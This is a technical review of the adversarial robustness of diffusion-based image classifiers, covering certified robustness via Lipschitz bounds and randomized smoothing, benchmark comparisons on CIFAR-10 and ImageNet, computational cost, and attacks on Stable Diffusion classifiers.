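1. Let F be the denoiser's squared error divided by D, the number of pixel values. If the pixel values and the network's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, so does F.
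2. Treat the target image in the error as fixed for now. Moving the input x then only shifts the bell curve from which the noisy images come. The gradient of the average therefore depends on the slope of the bell curve and not on the slope of the network: ∇E[F(x + σε)] = E[ε F(x + σε)] / σ.
3. Along any single direction, the average absolute value of ε is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Since F is at most 1, the gradient is no longer than 0.80/σ.
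4. The input is also the target that the denoiser's output has to match. This adds at most 2/√D to the gradient, or 0.036 for CIFAR-10.

After combining the noise levels and applying the softmax, Chen and colleagues get a certified ℓ2 radius of

R = √2 (p_A − p_B) / [(√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ w_t/σ_t],

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, and w_t is the weight on noise level σ_t. Their proof also divides the term from step 4 by σ, which a direct calculation doesn't support. This makes a difference only at high noise, and step 3 has enough slack that it probably doesn't affect the radii they report.

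The proof assumes that the network is smooth and that its outputs are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, but not that the network has learned anything. The same limit on steepness would therefore apply to the network trained with cross-entropy, which had 0% robust accuracy, if its outputs were clipped too. This limit, the Lipschitz property, can't explain why one network is robust and the other is fragile, although Chen and colleagues call it a key factor behind the robustness of diffusion classifiers. Training affects robustness by determining the gap between the classes.

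The guarantee is weak in practice. Even if p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, the radius can't exceed about 0.39, and for real images it is far smaller. With the classifier's ordinary weights, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002. Changing one colour value of one pixel by one brightness level moves an image by 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a typical certificate doesn't cover even that change.

Low noise levels are the main reason the radius is so small, because the formula divides each weight by σ. Chen and colleagues raised the average radius to 0.009 by using equal weights, and to 0.156 by ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5. These weights make the bound easier to prove, but they also change the classifier. The researchers warn that its actual robustness could fall, since it then has to classify noisier images.

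The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes the steepest possible change all the way from the original image to the attacked one. When the group searched for steep points on CIFAR-10, the largest gradient it found was below 0.02, far less than the Lipschitz constant of about 1.3 that corresponds to a ceiling of 0.39. The classifier may well be much smoother than the proof shows. But the search, like an attack, can miss the worst cases, so its result is not a guarantee.

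### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii by using how the classifier behaves around each particular image. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the image, classifies every copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

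R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the noise level, and p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that the underlying classifier assigns to the top class and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. In practice, researchers usually estimate only p_A and assume the classifier assigns all remaining copies to one other class, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a 90% share for the top class gives a certified radius of 0.32, and a 99% share gives 0.58.

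The proof considers the worst classifier that would produce the observed share. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. It does the most damage if a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the top class from the rest, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across. In that case, the top class's share falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same share loses fewer copies, so the guarantee holds for every classifier, including ones that make random choices. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the classifier.

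Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It first classifies about 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classifies many more to find a high-confidence lower bound on p_A. If that bound is not above one half, it abstains. The usual failure probability is 0.001 per image. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in security-critical uses. In a test on 512 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most about 0.5, which barely affects the reported accuracy.

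The number of copies limits the radius more severely. Even if all n copies receive the same label, one can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n), with a failure probability of 0.001. For n = 1,000 this bound is 0.9931, which gives a certified radius of 0.62 when σ = 0.25. For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.99931 and the radius is 0.80, and for n = 100,000 the radius is still only 0.95.

No image can therefore have a certified radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, however robust the classifier is. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested one method with these settings on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 35.30% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0. Raising σ to 0.5 increased certified accuracy at 1.0 to 28.58%, but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 86.61% to 73.49%.

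### Diffusion classifiers for noisy images

Smoothing requires a base classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and the plain diffusion classifier isn't. It assumes its input is clean, adds noise to it, and measures how well the denoiser recovers the input. If the input is already noisy, the denoiser removes that noise too, and the classifier counts the removal as an error. The noise level given to the denoiser is also too low, because it leaves out the noise that was already there.

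Chen and colleagues solved this by estimating how likely the noisy image itself is under each class. Write x_τ for the noisy image and σ_τ for its noise level. Their first method, the exact posterior noised diffusion classifier (EPNDC), uses an ELBO that starts at σ_τ instead of at zero. At each higher level it adds more noise to get x_{t+1}, then estimates the slightly cleaner image x_t in two ways. The first estimate is a weighted average of the input and the noisier image,

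[(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) x_τ + (σ²_t − σ²_τ) x_{t+1}] / (σ²_{t+1} − σ²_τ).

The second estimate uses the same formula but replaces x_τ with the denoiser's output under class y, and σ_τ with zero. EPNDC picks the class with the smallest weighted squared difference between the two estimates. When σ_τ is zero, EPNDC reduces to the plain diffusion classifier.

The best weights for EPNDC are unknown. On images with noise of σ = 0.25, the weights from the derivation gave 67.5% accuracy, and ignoring all noise levels up to σ = 1 raised it to 82.8%. Weights that change linearly with σ gave 43.8%.

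The second method, the approximated posterior noised diffusion classifier (APNDC), is simpler. It denoises the input once without a label and uses the result as a stand-in for the clean image. It then adds more noise to the input, denoises it under each class, and picks the class with the smallest value of

Σ w_t ‖D(x_τ; σ_τ) − D(x_t; σ_t, y)‖².

Chen and colleagues show that APNDC roughly averages the evidence over many noisy versions of the same picture, using one extra pass through the network. The certificate still holds despite the approximation in APNDC, since the smoothing theorem applies to any classifier. The approximation can only affect how often the classifier is right on noisy copies, and therefore the size of the certified radius.

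### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main competing methods also use a diffusion model, but only to clean up each noisy copy before an ordinary network classifies it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) uses a single denoising step, which made the network more accurate than the usual many-step process did. DensePure (2023) uses several steps and takes a vote over repeated runs.

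Denoising an image before classifying it can change it greatly at high noise, because the cleaned image equals the original plus the noise level σ times the error in the estimated noise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model then fills in details from the wrong class. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that causes especially misleading errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

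The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at four ℓ2 radii. "More data" means the final network also learned from images outside CIFAR-10.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| DensePure, more data | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues, more data | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
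| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 only | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

APNDC leads at the two smallest radii, is level with Hedayatnia and colleagues' method at 0.75, and is more than eight points behind it at 1.0. The result at 0.5 is probably the most useful because 0.5 is the standard ℓ2 limit. APNDC's guaranteed accuracy there is 70.7%, slightly above the 69.73% accuracy that the ℓ∞-trained network in the earlier comparison kept under an actual ℓ2 attack, though networks trained for ℓ2 attacks keep about 85% or more.

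APNDC's lead over the methods that denoise first is smaller than Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests. They list 73.8% at a radius of 0.25 for the method of Carlini and colleagues, who report 76.7%, or 79.3% after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also tested only 512 images, which gives margins of error of about 3 to 4 points, while Carlini and colleagues used the whole test set. The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned network that learned only from CIFAR-10, since APNDC uses no extra data either. APNDC leads it by 5.5, 6.9 and 5.0 points at the first three radii, which is more than the margin of error, but the 1.8-point lead at 1.0 is within it.

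On the other hand, APNDC's 54.5% would probably have been higher if Chen and colleagues had been able to use the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image instead of 10,000. With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.75 requires showing that p_A is at least 0.99865. With 10,000 copies, at most three may receive a different label, whereas with 100,000 about a hundred may.

The table also combines different settings, so no single version of APNDC achieves all the results in its row. The results up to 0.75 come from a version that is 91.2% accurate without a perturbation, and the result at 1.0 comes from a noisier version that is only 77.3% accurate.

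Chen and colleagues also tried denoising each noisy copy and passing the result to the plain diffusion classifier. This certified 68.8% at 0.25, 41.2% at 0.75 and 25.6% at 1.0. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network trained only on CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning, reached 70.6%, 40.0% and 26.1% in the same role. Replacing the ordinary network with a diffusion classifier therefore doesn't seem to help. The improvement comes from classifying the noisy image directly, and it still depends on the method. EPNDC did better than denoising followed by the diffusion classifier at 0.25 (77.4%), but worse at 0.75 (35.7%) and 1.0 (24.4%).

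### ImageNet and newer methods

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and used only 1,000 noisy copies of each. They quickly ruled out unlikely classes to save computation. They retrained the competing methods at this resolution, without extra data. The "Consistency" method in the table trains an ordinary network to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an image.

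| Method, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| Consistency | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

APNDC's lead is larger here than on CIFAR-10, even though the other methods used ten times as many copies. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above 0.62, so APNDC's figures for 0.75 and 1.0 come from a version with more noise. That version's accuracy without a perturbation is 43.5%, compared with 54.4% for the version used for the first two columns.

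Methods that denoise first have certified much larger shares of full-size images. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of 100. These results aren't comparable with APNDC's 38.3% because the networks were larger and the same ℓ2 radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger image. A 224 × 224 image has about twelve times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so an attacker with the same ℓ2 limit can change each value by only about 29% as much on average.

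Newer work has mostly improved smoothing itself. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, so one system can handle both small and large radii. The certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise level and one for the class. On full-size ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. The group checked its proofs in Lean, a computer proof language. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Both methods use ordinary networks to make the final decision. It is unclear how much of APNDC's advantage at small radii, which dates from 2024, would remain if both APNDC and ordinary networks used the latest smoothing techniques.

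### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The certificates cover changes within a given ℓ2 distance, while the main attacks on RDC limited the ℓ∞ distance. If an attacker changes each of an image's D values by e, the ℓ2 distance is e√D. For CIFAR-10, √D is 55.4, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/55.4.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ change fully covered | APNDC's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
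| 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 70.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.45/255 | 54.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 38.2 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | Not reported |

With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. Only the highest noise level that Chen and colleagues used, σ = 1, could therefore certify a radius of 1.74, and they don't report results at that radius. In Sun and colleagues' tests with σ = 1, a method that denoises images before classifying them certified only 7.32% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75. APNDC might do better, but its certified accuracy falls steeply between radii of 0.25 and 1.0, so a high figure at 1.74 is unlikely.

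So there is no useful guarantee for the threat model in which RDC reached 75.67%. The figure could still be right, because a classifier can resist far larger changes than anyone can prove it resists. Attacks under the ℓ∞ limit also use only some of the directions that an ℓ2 certificate has to cover.

### What the certificates leave uncovered

The large certificates apply to APNDC and EPNDC with a vote over thousands of noisy copies, not to the plain diffusion classifier. The plain classifier also uses images with very little noise, while the noised versions use only images with a noise level of at least σ_τ. Chen and colleagues think the plain classifier is more robust and recommend it for practical use, but they support this with an intuitive argument, not a proof. For now, the plain classifier's only guarantee is the Lipschitz bound.

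Smoothing also gives little evidence about whether the learned score causes robustness, because the theorem applies to any classifier. It turns accuracy on randomly noised images into a guarantee against adversarial perturbations. APNDC's results show that a diffusion model classifies noisy images accurately. The score-based classifier did too but had no robustness under PGD, so this ability alone doesn't protect a classifier that isn't smoothed.

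An attacker still has options against a certified classifier. StAdv bends images, and the results can lie far outside the certified radius. An attacker can also stay within the radius and push the vote close to a tie. The theorem guarantees that the right class would still win a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system uses far fewer. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could therefore make the system abstain much of the time.

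RDC has no useful guarantee of either kind. Its first step can double an attacker's change of 8/255, so the plain classifier could receive an image up to 3.48 from the original in ℓ2 distance. A certificate of that radius for the plain classifier would also cover RDC, but the Lipschitz bound reaches only 0.39. One could instead smooth RDC as a whole, since the theorem allows any underlying classifier. This would require running both steps on thousands of noisy copies of each image, and RDC would first have to become accurate on such copies.

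## How much do diffusion classifiers cost, and does the cost weaken the evidence?

To classify one image, a diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class and noise level. That takes K × T passes for K classes and T noise levels, while an ordinary network needs one. This count, called the number of function evaluations (NFE), is 10,000 for ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, and a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the same noise levels.

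Chen and colleagues timed several CIFAR-10 classifiers on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. In the table, N is the number of steps of likelihood maximization, usually five.

| Classifier | Network passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 101 | 0.60 |
| RDC, faster network | N + T | 1.43 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | K × T | 9.76 |
| RDC, original network | N + K × T | 9.86 |

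The plain classifier is roughly a thousand times slower than the adversarially trained network, and the faster version of RDC is about 140 times slower. Likelihood maximization adds only 0.10 seconds, so nearly all the time goes into comparing the classes.

This computation adds little robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit. Chen and colleagues also list a method that runs an adversarially trained network nine times on transformed copies of the image. Its published robust accuracy is 72.66%, three points below RDC's 75.67%. Under the ℓ2 limit, the gap grows to about 11 points, with 71.09% for this method and 82.03% for RDC.

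### Using the same noise for every class

The easiest way to reduce computation is to add noise to the image once and test every class on the same noisy copy. Li and colleagues compare this to a paired test in statistics, which removes the variation shared by both sides of a comparison.

The one-pixel example shows how much this can save. The class means are +1 and −1, the pixel has value 0.4, and σ is 1. Suppose the image also has 3,071 other values, all 0, and that each of these has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes.

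1. For one noise draw, the squared error at the informative pixel is (0.6 + ε)²/4 under the right class and (−1.4 + ε)²/4 under the wrong one. Each of the other values adds ε_j²/4 under either class, where ε_j is its own noise.
2. The expected gap between the two classes is 0.74 − 0.34 = 0.40, because the other values contribute equally to both.
3. If the classes share the noise, the other contributions cancel exactly. The gap for one draw is 0.4 − ε, which has a standard deviation of 1.0.
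4. If each class gets its own noise, nothing cancels. Each ε_j²/4 has a variance of 1/8, so 3,071 values under two classes give a variance of about 768. The informative pixel adds less than 1, and the standard deviation is about 27.7.

Making the average gap twice its standard error takes 25 draws with shared noise and about 19,200 with separate noise.

Real networks save less, probably because the label changes the network's output in much of the picture and the errors don't cancel exactly. Clark and Jaini found that with shared noise, Imagen needed about 100 times fewer samples on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues plotted the errors for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, which varied widely from one noise draw to the next, but the difference in error between the labels "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier.

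Chen and colleagues report in their paper on certified robustness that reusing the same noise at every noise level doesn't help. In the example, the random part of the gap at level σ is −4σ³ε/(1 + σ²)². For a given ε, this has the same sign at every level, so the random errors add up instead of averaging out.

Sharing noise between classes leaves the expected errors unchanged, so it shouldn't affect robustness once the classifier has averaged over enough draws. This fits the earlier finding that sharing noise made no difference when the classifier used all noise levels. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) still uses the technique to recognise facial expressions.

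Another approach is to learn a good noise pattern instead of averaging over random ones. *Noise Matters* (2025) reports that on ImageNet this was 3.19 points more accurate than averaging over five random patterns and took about 24% as long, including training. A fixed, learned pattern might be easier to attack than fresh noise, since the attacker would know it in advance.

### Using fewer noise levels

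Chen and colleagues found that using fewer noise levels reduced robustness, whether they kept only the lowest levels or a set spread evenly over the whole range. In that first paper, they attributed the loss to errors that no longer track the likelihood.

Their later paper gives a different explanation, that the errors vary too much between random draws. It says that with shared noise one can use as few as eight levels "without sacrificing accuracy". But the evidence is a chart of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, and neither paper reports an attack on an eight-level classifier with shared noise. Such an attack would help distinguish the two explanations, because shared noise should restore most of the robustness if random variation was the problem, but help little if the errors had stopped tracking the likelihood.

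The closest evidence comes from APNDC, the classifier for noisy images, which uses shared noise. Cutting the levels tenfold, from 1,000 to 100, lowered its provable robustness by only a few points, with certified accuracy falling from 82.2% to 80.7% at a radius of 0.25 and from 54.5% to 50.8% at 0.75. However, APNDC classifies each image by a vote over 10,000 noisy copies, which averages out many of the random errors in single classifications. The plain classifier has no such vote, and 100 levels is still far more than eight.

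### Discarding unlikely classes

The classifier only has to find the class with the smallest error, so it can stop evaluating classes whose error is clearly higher. For the 37 breeds in Oxford Pets, Li and colleagues first tried every class 25 times, kept the best five, and tried each of those another 225 times. This reduced the number of passes per image from 9,250 to 2,050, which took 18 seconds. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Stable Diffusion still took about 1,000 seconds per image.

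After at least 20 samples, Clark and Jaini use a statistical test to drop any class whose errors are significantly larger than those of the current leader. This cut computation by a factor of eight to ten on top of the savings from shared noise.

Chen and colleagues call their version sift-and-refine:

1. Compute the error of every remaining class at one noise level.
2. Remove each class whose error exceeds the smallest by more than a fixed threshold.
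3. Repeat at a few more noise levels.
4. Start new totals for the surviving classes, add up their errors over a larger set of levels, and pick the smallest.

This method cut the time to certify one ImageNet image about 30-fold, from an estimated three million seconds (35 days) to about 100,000 seconds (28 hours). According to the paper's introduction, its techniques together reduce the work on ImageNet by a factor of 1,000, but combining this 30-fold saving with the tenfold saving from fewer noise levels gives a factor of only about 300.

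Later methods refine the same idea. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the classes in a tree and rules out whole branches before comparing individual classes. *BiGain* (2026) eliminates classes in stages and also compresses the image representation inside the network.

Early elimination could weaken a classifier under attack. If an attacker gets the true class removed in the first stage, later stages cannot restore it. The first stage also uses few noise levels, the setting in which Chen and colleagues found lower robust accuracy. But the true class only has to avoid elimination at that stage, which is easier than ranking first.

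Elimination also makes testing harder, because removing a class is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. A proper attack should target the first-stage errors directly as well as the final ones. Certificates from randomized smoothing don't have this problem.

### Scoring all classes in one pass

Multi-head diffusion, the faster network in RDC, removes the factor K. Its enlarged last layer produces 30 values per pixel for CIFAR-10 instead of three. Chen and colleagues used distillation, so the new network was trained to match the original network's prediction under every label for each noisy training image.

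Distillation made RDC about seven times faster but lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.7 points under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ drop is about 23 of the 512 images, although Chen and colleagues write that robustness and accuracy "remain intact". They suggest that the distilled network does slightly worse because distillation gives every pairing of image and label equal weight, however improbable.

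Each new set of classes needs its own distilled network, and for ImageNet the last layer would have to produce 3,000 values per pixel. The certification paper uses sift-and-refine instead because that method needs no further training.

### Faster generative classifiers

Other generative models can compute a likelihood with much less computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a visual autoregressive model. The model turns an image into 680 tokens, each from a fixed list of visual patterns, and arranges them in maps from coarse to fine. It predicts each map from the coarser ones and the class label. Only one pass per class is needed to get the probabilities of all the tokens, and their product is the likelihood of the tokenized image.

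Their classifier also eliminates classes in stages. It compares all classes on the six coarsest maps and keeps ten, then compares those ten on all the maps and keeps three. For the final choice, it averages the likelihood over three slightly noisy versions of the image's features. The group trained the model further to give images a higher likelihood under the right label and a lower one under wrong labels.

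The table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes, with computation in billions of arithmetic operations per image.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier using DiT | 90.30 | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.32 | 4,649 |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary network | 91.90 | 4.1 |

The autoregressive classifier needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,100 times more than ResNet-50.

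Chen, Inouye and Gao tested the token-based classifier on natural changes, such as sketches instead of photographs, but not on adversarial perturbations. It did not share the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches. They also found that a little random noise in an image's features changed 69% of its tokens, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same, which suggests that the classifier may be fragile. Converting features to tokens has no useful derivative, so a gradient attack would need a method such as BPDA to give a meaningful result.

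Models that generate images quickly don't necessarily classify well. MeanFlow, a model designed to generate an image in very few steps, reached 50.30% accuracy in the same study with 25 samples per class, compared with 86.32% for DiT. In their first paper, Huanran Chen and colleagues hoped that more efficient generators would reduce the number of noise levels, but in their second they concluded that building classifiers from such models seems difficult.

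### How the cost limits testing

An attack takes far more compute than a single prediction because it runs the classifier many times. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, normally makes up to 5,000 queries per image. At 9.76 seconds each, these would take about 13.6 hours if run one by one, compared with 50 seconds for an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack runs Square Attack only on images that are still classified correctly after its other attacks. For the 184 images that the plain classifier still got right at the end, the queries alone would take 104 days on one card. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, they would take more than five years if the classifier got the same proportion right.

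Gradient-based attacks need fewer steps, but each step also requires a backward pass through every evaluation. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, 100 steps take about 49 minutes per image, and repeating them for each of nine wrong classes takes over seven hours. Processing several images at once saves time only if the card has spare capacity. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes AutoAttack's designers, who describe it as "computationally affordable", which is true for ordinary networks but not for these classifiers.

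Diffusion classifiers take so much compute that Chen and colleagues used only small test sets, which makes their results less precise but doesn't bias them.

Weaker attacks make a classifier look more robust than it is. The main example is the lack of an exact attack on RDC with all five steps of likelihood maximization. Limited compute also weakened Chen and colleagues' attack on DiffPure. They averaged each gradient over ten noise draws, although their own analysis recommended 640. This favoured DiffPure, so it doesn't explain RDC's lead.

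Limited computation has the opposite effect in certification, because using fewer noisy copies lowers the certified accuracy. Chen and colleagues also used small images in their ImageNet test, but they attributed this to the lack of a class-conditional diffusion model for 256 × 256 pixels, not to cost.

The paper's counts of network passes for CIFAR-10 are ten times too high. The number of passes is copies × noise levels × classes, so 100 noise levels require 10,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁷ passes, but the paper gives 10⁸. For 1,000 levels, it gives 10⁹ instead of 10⁸.

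The paper gives 4 × 10⁸ passes for DensePure and says that APNDC with 100 levels needs a quarter as many. The DensePure figure also seems to be ten times too high. For ImageNet, the paper counts 400 DensePure passes per noisy copy, which would make 4 × 10⁷ for the 100,000 copies usual on CIFAR-10. The ratio of one to four would then be correct, but APNDC needs fewer passes in total only because it uses fewer copies. It needs about 1,000 passes per copy, more than DensePure. APNDC with 1,000 levels, which produced the best certified results, needs about 2.5 times as many passes as DensePure in total.

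The heavy computation also discourages other groups from checking the results. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences based on image compression, reports that Lee and Kim's purification method takes over an hour to process 100 images. The paper therefore compares its defence mainly with published figures and adds only a small attack test of its own. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also names the computation needed for full gradients as a reason diffusion-based defences are hard to evaluate. By contrast, Mei and colleagues' classifier is much smaller, which made it practical to test on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

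Slowness alone does not protect a diffusion classifier, because an attacker may have more computing power or patience than a research group. An attacker could also search for adversarial examples on a faster version of the classifier. If the 9.76 seconds correspond to 1,000 noise levels, an eight-level version with shared noise would take about 0.08 seconds per query, or six and a half minutes for 5,000 queries. Testing each resulting image on the full classifier would take only one slow prediction. The same experiment would also measure the robustness of the eight-level version, on far more than 512 images.

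## Does the robustness extend to text-to-image models and to natural changes in the data?

Nearly all the attack results so far concern small diffusion models trained on the classes in the test dataset. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion are far larger, were trained on billions of captioned images, and can classify without further training. Few published attacks target classifiers built on these models, and those attacks are weak. Researchers know more about how such classifiers handle natural changes in the data, such as sketches, unusual backgrounds or images from a new hospital.

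### Stable Diffusion classifiers under attack

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* uses 1,024 CIFAR-10 images to test a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2.0. The classifier compares all ten classes at 50 noise levels, drops the five with the largest errors, and compares the other five at 500 levels.

The paper also proposes a fine-tuning method called truth maximization. It perturbs training images with an attack, then trains Stable Diffusion to remove noise from them when given the correct label. Training updates small added matrices and leaves most of the original weights fixed. The method resembles adversarial training with the denoising error as the loss, except that it does not search for perturbations against the model being trained.

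The table shows accuracy in per cent. All attacks limit the perturbation to 0.05, which is about 13/255 in ℓ∞ but only a tenth of the usual ℓ2 limit. FGSM takes a single gradient step.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion classifier | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.51 | 89.44 | Not reported |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 39.77 | 50.17 | Not reported |
| PGD with 40 steps, ℓ∞ | 0.0 | 42.30 | 70.02 |
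| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 79.52 | 82.81 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 37.52 | 81.18 | 86.05 |

These attacks used the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 to create images that were then tested on the diffusion classifier. The search never used Stable Diffusion's own gradients or denoising errors, so the attacks were neither white-box nor adaptive for the diffusion classifier, though the paper calls them both.

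AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, but it left the diffusion classifier with 79.52% accuracy, while PGD left it with 42.30%. This is probably because both attacks were run against a ResNet-50. AutoAttack only had to fool the ResNet-50, and some of its searches look for the smallest change that does so. PGD kept raising the ResNet-50's loss for all 40 steps, which may have produced changes that also affect other models. An attacker who knows the diffusion classifier can still use the PGD images, so the classifier's robust accuracy at this limit is at most about 42%, and 79.52% is not a useful estimate of it.

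The PGD images show that attacks made against another network fool the diffusion classifier less often than the two other ordinary networks, whose accuracy fell to 0%. But the gain from fine-tuning may be limited to one kind of attack, because training and testing used the same kind. The fine-tuned model was also chosen by its accuracy on the test set, which peaked after 200 of the 3,000 training steps. By the last step, its accuracy under the ℓ∞ AutoAttack was lower than before fine-tuning.

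*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 to recognise seven facial expressions. Its training requires the denoising error under a wrong description to exceed the error under the right one by a margin that grows with the difficulty of the image. The classifier was 89.18% accurate on unaltered faces and 72.33% accurate under AutoAttack's version of PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Three leading discriminative networks were between 16% and 34% accurate under the same attack.

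Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 image, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 alters each value by about 0.3 brightness levels, compared with 2.3 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the same limit restricts the attack more here. The classifier used a single noise level in this test, so its gradients may vary a lot between noise draws, and the paper doesn't mention averaging them. Square Attack had only 50 queries per image, a hundredth of the usual number. A stronger attack could well reduce the 72.33%.

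### The encoder comes before the noise

A classifier built on Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed version of the picture rather than to its pixels. The encoder that compresses the picture is an ordinary neural network, and it receives the attacker's perturbation before any noise can mask it.

Let E be the encoder and J the matrix of its derivatives. A small perturbation δ changes the compressed picture by approximately

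E(x + δ) − E(x) ≈ Jδ.

If the encoder triples the ℓ2 length of some pixel change, a change of length 0.5 becomes one of length 1.5 in the compressed picture. A limit on the pixel change therefore doesn't by itself usefully limit the change that reaches the denoiser. Likewise, if the encoder stretches changes by at most a factor of three, a certified radius of R for the compressed picture guarantees a radius of only R/3 in the pixels. Proving any such maximum is difficult for a large network.

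An attacker could also aim at the encoder alone, by choosing an image x′ of another class and minimizing

‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖².

If this distance reached zero, the denoiser would receive exactly what it receives for x′, and averaging over more noise draws or noise levels would not help. The distance is unlikely to reach zero within 8/255, but a partial shift may be enough to change the decision. Each step of this search needs only one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, so the heavy computation of the denoising comparisons would no longer limit the attacker. The attacks made on a ResNet-50 don't measure how well this search would work against a diffusion classifier, so that still has to be tested.

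Models that work directly on pixels, such as Imagen and the CIFAR-10 models in Chen and colleagues' experiments, don't have this weak point. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) favours pixel-level models for a different design, in which the diffusion model removes noise before a separate network classifies the image.

### Shape bias and human-like errors

Robustness can also mean staying accurate when images change for ordinary reasons. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested zero-shot classifiers on 17 datasets of sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs and similar images, which 90 people had also classified.

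One dataset combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture. People choose the shape 96% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 follows it only 21% of the time. Imagen reached 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Imagen's mistakes also resembled human mistakes more than any earlier model's did. But both diffusion models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and Imagen did badly on images with only fine detail left.

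Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise in training teaches a model to ignore fine texture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise during testing. Much of the effect therefore doesn't require a generative model. With noise during testing, though, the network's accuracy across the 17 datasets fell from 56% to 43%.

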